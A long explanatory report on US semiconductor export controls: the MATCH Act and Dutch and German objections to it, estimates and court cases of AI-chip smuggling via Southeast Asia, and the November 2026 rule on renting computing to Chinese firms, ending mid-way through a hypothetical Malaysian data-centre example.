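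Beyond that list, American officials would have to control any chipmaking tool that China and the other countries of concern can't make well enough and in large enough numbers to meet at least 75 percent of their own current demand. The test keeps American and allied companies from giving up sales of tools that China could easily replace. But it depends on what Chinese companies can make on the day the bill becomes law, so a tool could stay controlled long after they had caught up.

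The bill also restricts almost all supplies to certain companies. It names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law. It also covers Chinese toolmakers and any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips. The restrictions apply even to companies that have only a joint research agreement with one of these firms. Factories that foreign companies already own in China are exempt, which matters to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea.

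The Senate version, as Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced it, sets out this timetable:

| Days after enactment | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start talks with allied governments |
| 60 | Give Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered |
| 90 | Brief Congress on the talks, including possible incentives for allies |
| 150 | Tighten controls on American equipment, and certify whether each ally has matched them |
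| Up to 240 | Certify late, if the ally is already taking concrete steps |

If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the extended one at the end of August. If an ally failed the test, the Commerce Department would have to claim control over that ally's chipmaking equipment, generally refuse licences to send it to China, and require a licence for servicing.

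The legal claim could cover any foreign machine with more than zero American content, or with a chip inside that was presumably designed or made using American technology. All modern lithography machines need chips. The Commerce Department could lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own.

The House and Senate versions differ on points that matter to an ally, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. In the Senate version, American law extends to an ally's equipment only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to keep negotiating could hesitate to certify either. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026),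 American law extends automatically unless officials certify that every allied supplier has complied. The House version as introduced would also expire after five years, while the Senate version has no end date.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors mainly argue, as in the game, that a control on one supplier achieves little if another can fill the order. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill as closing the "allied gap". The sponsors also want to stop China's leading chipmakers from buying equipment for an older factory and then moving it to a more advanced one. That is why the bill covers whole companies as well as individual factories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

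The case also rests on fairness, because American toolmakers have given up servicing work since 2022 while ASML and Tokyo Electron have kept it. ChinaTalk suggests that servicing in China brings in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income, but that must be too high for ASML, whose worldwide service business made up 25.1 percent of its sales in 2025. That figure comes from Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites ASML's annual report.

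A law would also make American promises more reliable. Since Washington suspended the affiliates rule and made the H200 deal, allies that restrict their own companies have reason to fear that it will later bargain away the policy it asked them to join. Under the MATCH Act, a president could not drop the equipment controls without going back to Congress. ChinaTalk describes this permanence as one of the bill's biggest effects, though a five-year limit would weaken it.

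Opponents see the same feature as a defect. Amuse on X argues that the president should be free to accept any offer from an ally, including one that Congress did not foresee. The bill limits that freedom, but allies can more easily ignore a threat that the president can withdraw at any moment.

### What the Dutch and the Germans object to

The Dutch government objects first to being coerced. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has lobbied against the bill in Washington since June. He said then that the Netherlands also wants to keep sensitive technology from causing harm, but wants to do so voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Sovereignty also matters in practice because the Dutch parliament can question and vote out a Dutch minister who refuses a licence, but has no power over an official in Washington who does the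 same.

In *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reports that Sjoerdsma also says the bill covers technology that can't make AI chips. He is partly right. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and Hindustan Times warns that a ban would stop it from expanding that production. But some immersion DUV machines can make both these and advanced chips. SMIC uses its DUV machines to make processors for Huawei, although industry insiders estimate that only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. A ban limited to machines used for advanced chips would depend on knowing how a Chinese factory uses them after delivery.

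ASML would lose a lot of money. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, has estimated that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be between €4.6 billion and €4.9 billion. The estimate probably includes some lost sales of new machines, because servicing alone could explain a loss that large only if China accounted for more than half of ASML's service income worldwide.

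Dassen also argues that the bill would speed up China's work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and the earlier evidence on Huawei suggests that limits on equipment have so far slowed China more than they have helped it. The warning is more convincing for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are much closer to their foreign rivals. If ASML had to abandon its machines in China, a Chinese competitor could also gain some of ASML's knowledge by hiring its local staff and taking the machines apart.

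Germany has its own companies to protect, since ASML depends on two German suppliers, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. It also reports that Zeiss warned the American measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt chip supplies.

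After that meeting, Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that Europe's own controls had "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But the sponsors object mainly to sales and repairs that European law allows, so even perfect enforcement of that law would not satisfy them.

European governments are less united on what to do if the bill passes. France said the EU would respond if the law harmed European companies, while a Polish deputy minister urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. An EU law can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU tried this in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but many large European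 companies left Iran anyway to keep their access to the American market. ASML would face the same choice, and it also relies on American components.

### Selling chips while blocking machines

Sjoerdsma has complained that the United States still allows very advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter limits from its allies, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), an article on a German website for investors. To the Dutch government, this can look like a policy that lets Nvidia keep its Chinese customers while making ASML give up its own.

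A government could defend the combination on security grounds. If it wants China to stay dependent on foreign chips, it might sell China some chips but refuse it lithography machines, because a chip is out of date after a few years while a machine can produce chips for decades. David Sacks made roughly this argument for allowing Nvidia's sales. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, which depends on China even more than ASML does, would also lose sales under the bill.

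But the defence is stronger as an economic argument than as a way to persuade allies, because the United States collects 25 percent on the H200s it licenses for China, while the bill would give the Netherlands no compensation for ASML's losses.

The complaint may soon be out of date. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Congress also plans to pass the MATCH Act together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. If both become law, American chip companies and European toolmakers will face new limits.

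### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. The bill then stalled until its supporters sought to attach it to the defence authorisation bill that Congress passes every year. Legislators often add other measures to that bill because few of them want to vote against the whole package. In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act. He was the last leader whose approval was needed. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little.

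One change does help ASML. The original bill required a licence for servicing restricted machines and told officials to refuse it as a matter of policy. The new version still requires American permission but does not ban servicing outright. How much this helps will depend on how often officials grant permission. The change also leaves the Trump administration something to bargain with, which the original bill would largely have taken away.

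Neither house had passed the final defence package, and a vote was likely around mid-December. The Dutch government was still trying to have the MATCH Act removed from it. Members of the Dutch parliament warned Congress in a letter that the act risked undermining the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

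If the bill passes, the Dutch will turn to the administration. Sjoerdsma told reporters that whether to implement the law "is a choice that the administration can make", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. That is too optimistic if the final text keeps the wording of both April versions, which said that officials "shall" issue the regulations. But the administration would still decide whether Dutch rules had the same practical effect as American ones, and it could be generous. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has agreed to keep talking and pointed out that the bill came from Congress.

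### Cooperation without a deadline

The United States has also tried to coordinate its allies without threats. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The declaration has no legal force. Its signatories say they will protect sensitive technology from countries of concern, but each decides what to control.

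Joining Pax Silica requires very little of a government and may bring investment or better access to American technology. In terms of the game, it offers allies some of the benefits of a payment without requiring them to stop selling. Over several years, it could still reduce what allies would lose by joining a control, because a country with more customers and suppliers among its allies has less to fear from losing the Chinese market or from Chinese limits on minerals.

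The Pax Silica declaration is a promise to cooperate, and it doesn't settle whether ASML may repair a machine in Shanghai. The Dutch took part in the launch without signing the declaration, and signing would not have required them to change their export licences. The Senate's MATCH bill describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best way to align the controls. It would require officials to outline such incentives within 90 days, but it provides no money for them.

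## How do controlled chips reach China, and who can stop them?

AI chips are much easier to smuggle than the machines covered by the MATCH Act. A lithography machine is about as big as a bus and its maker's engineers maintain it for years, while an AI server fits on a pallet and may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China. The largest known smuggling cases run through Southeast Asia, where American officials have no police powers.

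### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Smugglers usually buy AI chips from sellers who believe, or say they believe, that the chips are going somewhere permitted. Officials call it diversion when someone passes a lawfully exported item to a forbidden user or country.

The buyer may be a shell company with no data centre that orders for someone else, or a real business that names itself as the end user and then resells the servers. The goods may also travel to a third country and leave again under new paperwork. Traders call this transshipment, and it is legal for most goods, so a diverted server doesn't stand out in a busy port. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that smuggling is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics and each one makes the others harder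 to spot.

The way companies sell AI chips also helps smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Many of these servers then pass through a few large distributors to many small, scattered resellers. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew it planned to divert the chips, though they aren't allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is liable under American law because the rules apply to the chips wherever they go, but American officials may be unable to see its records.

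Sellers inside China have less to hide because selling these chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. It cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024. Some buyers also leave public records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions that acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Minzu University of China, which awarded a contract that included a facial-recognition server, though an awarded contract does not show that the chips arrived.

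### How many chips?

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light, and their estimates have grown. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), thought that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argued that smuggling was probably already large enough to undermine the controls significantly. It cited China's long history of smuggling American technology, usually without punishment, and the better performance and software of Nvidia's chips. Using published evidence and a probability model, CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000.

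In April 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed estimate covering 2024 and 2025. It compares its figures with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, counting chips of all types:

| Estimate | Year | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

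Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled over the two years had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Much of the difference comes from the mix of chips, since Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips in 2025 than ChinaTalk does.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many controlled chips are smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s that were allegedly diverted or had gone missing. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

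The second adjustment matters most. Suppose the known schemes delivered 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total smuggled would be about 190,000 if those schemes made up 80 percent of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they made up 10 percent. Epoch AI considers any share in that range plausible and puts the middle at 25 percent, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and nobody has the data to tell which.

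Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The two low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range is still very wide because both are uncertain.

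The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for counting dealers. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases. One is an American indictment that prosecutors have yet to prove, and the other involves a company that nobody has charged.

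Still, the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than the roughly 220,000 that Epoch AI counts for all the H20s China imported before those chips needed a licence. If the high end were right, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

### Two punishments and two open cases

American officials have had their clearest successes against US companies. Hao Global, a Texas company, appears on Epoch AI's list with 1,776 chips, a figure from a plea deal. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). In both cases the goods had left the United States, but the company and its records were still there and subject to US law.

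In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers, though it had no room for most of them, and brokers allegedly sent them on to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment accuses the men of fooling an inspection by replacing the missing servers with ones that didn't work, fitted with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

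These are accusations, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that it explicitly places only $510 million worth there. American prosecutors could reach Super Micro's staff and records because the company is based in the United States. The buyer and brokers were abroad, and most of the servers are now allegedly in China, which does not want to return them.

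Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip, not an American request. In February 2025 police charged three men with fraud over servers that companies in Singapore had bought from American suppliers. Prosecutors have since added two more people and six companies. They allege that managers at the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the latest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, helped run two companies that bought 917 of Aperia's servers for more than $100 million. Police say the two companies had reason to believe the servers came from a crime. Shi's lawyer says he is cooperating, and a lawyer for Aperia's chief executive rejects the charges against his client, as Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports. Shi and the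 two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

The charges concern the lie to the supplier, so Singapore's prosecutors don't need to show that any chip reached China. That would be hard to prove, because the servers' last known destination was Malaysia. The suspects are in Singapore, but some of the suppliers' records are in the United States, and the records of what happened after the servers arrived are in Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders", Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

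This use of fraud law has a gap. A buyer who told the supplier the truth would have deceived nobody, and a supplier's employee who was in on the scheme might help conceal another buyer's lie.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, came under intense scrutiny in November 2026 during a leadership crisis at Nvidia. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia are all investigating its business, but none has announced charges against it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

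Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China largely because of a gap between two counts. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its processors but has not said how many it owns.

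The only penalty so far in Singapore was for giving the police inaccurate information. The authorities found that a former Megaspeed executive had done so knowingly, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to the country. The finding does not establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips. BIS can list a company because of such a risk without proving a crime. One of the six is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had prepaid to rent computing power from Megaspeed and others. Alibaba calls the subsidiary's listing a mistake and says it will challenge the decision, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

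| | Super Micro employees | Aperia and its customers | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Charged in the United States, unproven | Charged in Singapore, unproven | Under investigation, company not charged |
| Suspects | Staff of an American company | People and companies in Singapore | A Singapore company with Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries |
| Goods | Mostly in China, according to prosecutors | Last known in Malaysia | Imported into Malaysia; onward shipment unproven |
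| Evidence | Company records in the United States; brokers' records abroad | Buyers' records in Singapore; suppliers' records in the United States; shipping records in Malaysia | Nvidia's sales records in the United States; company records in Singapore; servers in Malaysia |
| Law | American export controls | Singapore's laws on fraud and money laundering | American export controls; Singapore's law on false declarations; Malaysia's permit rule |

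### Inspecting someone else's country

An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that an exported item is located and used as its licence specifies. American officials need the host government's consent to carry out a check in a country such as Singapore. Under a BIS policy of October 2022, a company can face trade restrictions if the host government blocks a check for 60 days. This threat works best on companies that want more American goods, and matters less to a shell company that has already received its servers.

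Singapore did agree to a visit in June 2025, when BIS officials went to Megaspeed with local police and interviewed its chief executive. More than a year later, investigators still hadn't publicly established whether chips were missing. Inspectors can see only what is in the building on the day they visit. Avellar and Grunewald explain that inspectors also need to know what ought to be there, but BIS's filings record what exporters have shipped over time, not what a data centre currently holds. The regulations don't require most companies to keep inventory logs. Inspectors should also check that the servers work, as the Super Micro indictment shows.

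If a check reveals a breach, American officials can fine a foreign company on their own, but collecting the money can be harder. To arrest someone abroad, they usually need extradition. Many extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking an American licence condition may not be a crime where the suspect lives. The same conduct may amount to fraud there, as in the Aperia case, but then the local police may want to prosecute the suspect themselves.

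Governments can also keep evidence from each other even when both want a case to succeed. The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June, when BIS wanted to inspect the company.

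From September 2025, Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with Super Micro, which it believed was involved in the transactions, but says it got little. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Super Micro says it has answered every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Teo declined to guess why the Americans had held back, but said law enforcement agencies often have their reasons. One likely reason is that the Justice Department was building its own case against Super Micro's staff, and prosecutors don't like to share evidence before they bring charges.

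BIS is a small agency for this work. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give it $450 million in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not fully meet its needs. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia hardware worth at least ten times that request. CSIS proposes shifting more of the enforcement work to the companies that sell and ship the chips, by certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies that report to BIS.

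More money would not have fixed everything in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after BIS asked for its sales records, but BIS took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. During that time, Nvidia's decision did not bind other sellers. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and the administration was holding back additions while it pursued a truce with China. Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay to Congress.

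The scope of Megaspeed's listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. BIS replies that other rules already cover advanced AI chips, so sending Megaspeed any such chip is now unlawful wherever it was made.

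### What the transit countries are willing to do

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to evade them. In The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, he describes talks on an arrangement to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement".

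This distinction predates the case. Shanmugam explained in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) that Singapore enforces export controls that groups of countries have agreed on. The American controls on AI chips are not among them. Enforcing the American controls would also be awkward in practice. Washington changed its terms for H20 sales to China more than once in 2025, so a Singaporean prosecutor would have had to treat the same sale differently at different times of the year, depending on how Washington's talks with Beijing were going.

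Singapore still has good reasons to act against smugglers, since its trade depends on a reputation for honest paperwork. About 6,000 American companies operate there, and its data centres need American chips. But most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 companies there accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, while only about 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use, won’t allow circumvention*. The gap mostly reflects where companies receive their bills, and is not itself a sign of smuggling. But it means Singapore's customs officers never see most of the servers they would have to police.

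Malaysia's written law goes further. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin through Malaysia. An unlicensed shipment to China can therefore break Malaysian law even if nobody lied to a supplier. The trade ministry is investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, under this rule. After months of investigation, it has not established whether any servers left the country, so the rule has not yet been shown to work.

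Malaysia also has commercial reasons to be cautious about enforcement, although its government says it may tighten the rules. Data centres in the region earn a lot from Chinese customers. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing power in Southeast Asia. A government that treated every such customer as a suspected smuggler could lose their business to a neighbouring country.

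The United Arab Emirates also appears in an American inquiry into organised chip smuggling, according to CNA. It passed its own law on dual-use goods in 2021, but American licences probably restrain its buyers more. The country belongs to one of the groups that BIS added to its chip controls in October 2023, so advanced chips going there needed a licence three years before those going to Singapore or Malaysia. An Emirati company that wants thousands more chips next year risks not getting them if this year's go missing, which gives the Emirati government less reason to build its own enforcement system.

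BIS extended a similar requirement to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries in November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not publish its evidence against each country. The change should still help prosecutors. A buyer in Singapore previously had to satisfy only the supplier. Now the supplier must first get an American licence, which requires detailed information about where the servers will go and who will use them, so the US government will have any false information on file.

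Tighter export controls also burden honest buyers. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* reports that shipments are stalling while companies work out what they must disclose. It adds that enforcement in the region used to be fairly inconsistent, and that some companies assumed nothing was wrong until customs stopped a shipment.

### Does smuggling pay?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker reportedly sold about $50 million worth of chips for more than twice that, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million. Some of the markup goes to middlemen and shippers, so the smuggler's profit is smaller.

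In civil cases, the Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to fine an offender up to twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials paid that maximum. A smuggler who buys a server for $300,000 and sells it for $450,000 to $600,000 makes $150,000 to $300,000 before other costs, and the maximum fine is $600,000. If that fine were the only penalty, smuggling would be profitable on average unless the chance of paying it was at least 25 to 50 percent, depending on the sale price.

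The real chance of a penalty is almost certainly lower. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but that includes smuggling reported in a newspaper. BIS still has to prove its case and find a violator who can pay. Applied Materials has the money and a business to protect, while a shell company may have nothing left in its account. Fortune counts nearly $420 million in American penalties and forfeitures over chip technology smuggled to China in the year to May 2026. Without the Applied Materials case, which involved machines rather than AI chips, the total is less than $170 million. By comparison, the Super Micro indictment alone concerns servers worth $2.5 billion.

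Anyone the police can reach must also weigh the risk of prison. The American act allows sentences of up to 20 years. In Singapore, Shi faces up to ten years on each of 41 charges. The maximum fines against him personally add up to S$20.5 million, or about $16 million, which is small compared with the value of the servers, more than $100 million. His two companies face fines of up to twice the criminal benefit, which they may be unable to pay.

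Singapore's police have also frozen about S$1 million in bank accounts and blocked the sale of a S$55 million house. Prosecutors say Aperia's chief executive used more than S$38 million from the alleged fraud to help buy the house. If the courts agree, Singapore can confiscate the proceeds without waiting for another country to extradite anyone or find the servers.

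## Can a rule on chips reach computing rented abroad?

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by remotely renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for this kind of access is about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggling. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence before chips go to a foreign data centre that rents more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can probably enforce this for new chips, because data centres depend on suppliers who must follow American law to get them. Its legal claim over chips that data centres had already installed is weaker.

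### From subsidiaries to tenants

Before the rule, there were two arguments for letting Chinese companies use controlled chips outside China. The weaker one was that the licence requirement for their foreign subsidiaries had lapsed in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the Diffusion Rule had written some older BIS guidance into the regulations, so companies could not tell how much of it was still valid. BIS settled the question of subsidiaries on 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement still applied to them.

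The confirmation dealt with companies that buy chips, not those that rent computing power. BIS had said that renting was outside its rules. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

Data-centre companies built a business on renting out computing power across borders. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China. But an operator had less reason to risk smuggling if it could sell the chips' computing power to the same customers, apparently legally.

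Congress considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict access to AI chips through cloud services. Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently because officials thought they needed the extra power. The bill has not become law, and in November the administration went ahead without it.

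### How much computing is too much?

The November rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to send these to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, companies based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined processing performance of a group of chips. The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. No licence exceptions apply, but BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

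An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. By the National Law Review's calculation, five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system or four of the newer GB300 also exceed it. Each rack has 72 chips.

A small installation would be enough to pass the limit. An H100 server holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed would draw about one megawatt. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

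At the efficiency assumed earlier, a customer who rents 757 H100s, just below the limit, would need about four and a half months to train DeepSeek's V3 and more than 50 years to train xAI's Grok 4. The limit therefore rules out frontier training on rented chips but still allows customers to train a model like V3. A year from now, the same chips could train a model equal to V3 in about six weeks, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

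A tenant can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of five buildings if the buildings work as one. BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. A company could still rent 757 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and use them to answer questions from different groups of users. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. If all the computing that ChinaTalk thinks China rents were split up this way, it would take about 1,350 separate data centres.

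Lawyers differ slightly on how to add up the chips that count toward the limit. Two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each exceed it together but not separately. WilmerHale write that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a site, which suggests combining the two. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to measure each customer group against the limit. A careful operator would use the combined total until BIS clarifies the rule.

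### Knowing the customer's customer

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and in export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A company that ships chips to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about how the operator checks its own customers and be able to show it to BIS. If the operator refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

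The operator must check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. This check is broader than the licence test, which depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that reorganise or spin off a foreign business to escape the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may treat a company that controls a tenant as its ultimate parent, even if the company doesn't own it.

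The BIS rule also applies if a tenant from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a Chinese company. If a London developer with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells its model to a hospital group in Shanghai, its chip supplier may now need a licence. Much will depend on how much of the developer's computing counts towards the limit. The rule restricts the chips used for a model, whereas in June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access to Anthropic's models directly, with doubtful legal authority.

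A data centre may provide computing for one exempt use, a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The system must do nothing else, so one that also generates text, images, software or other new content doesn't qualify. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that this exemption is uncertain, because BIS writes in its introduction to the rule that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

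### A Malaysian operator with one Chinese tenant

A hypothetical Malaysian-owned operator has 2,000 H100s. A Chinese company rents 600 of them, or about 9.5 million TPP, and local banks and universities rent the rest. The operator orders 500 more H100s from an American server builder. The Chinese company wants to rent 300 of these, which would bring its total to 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP.

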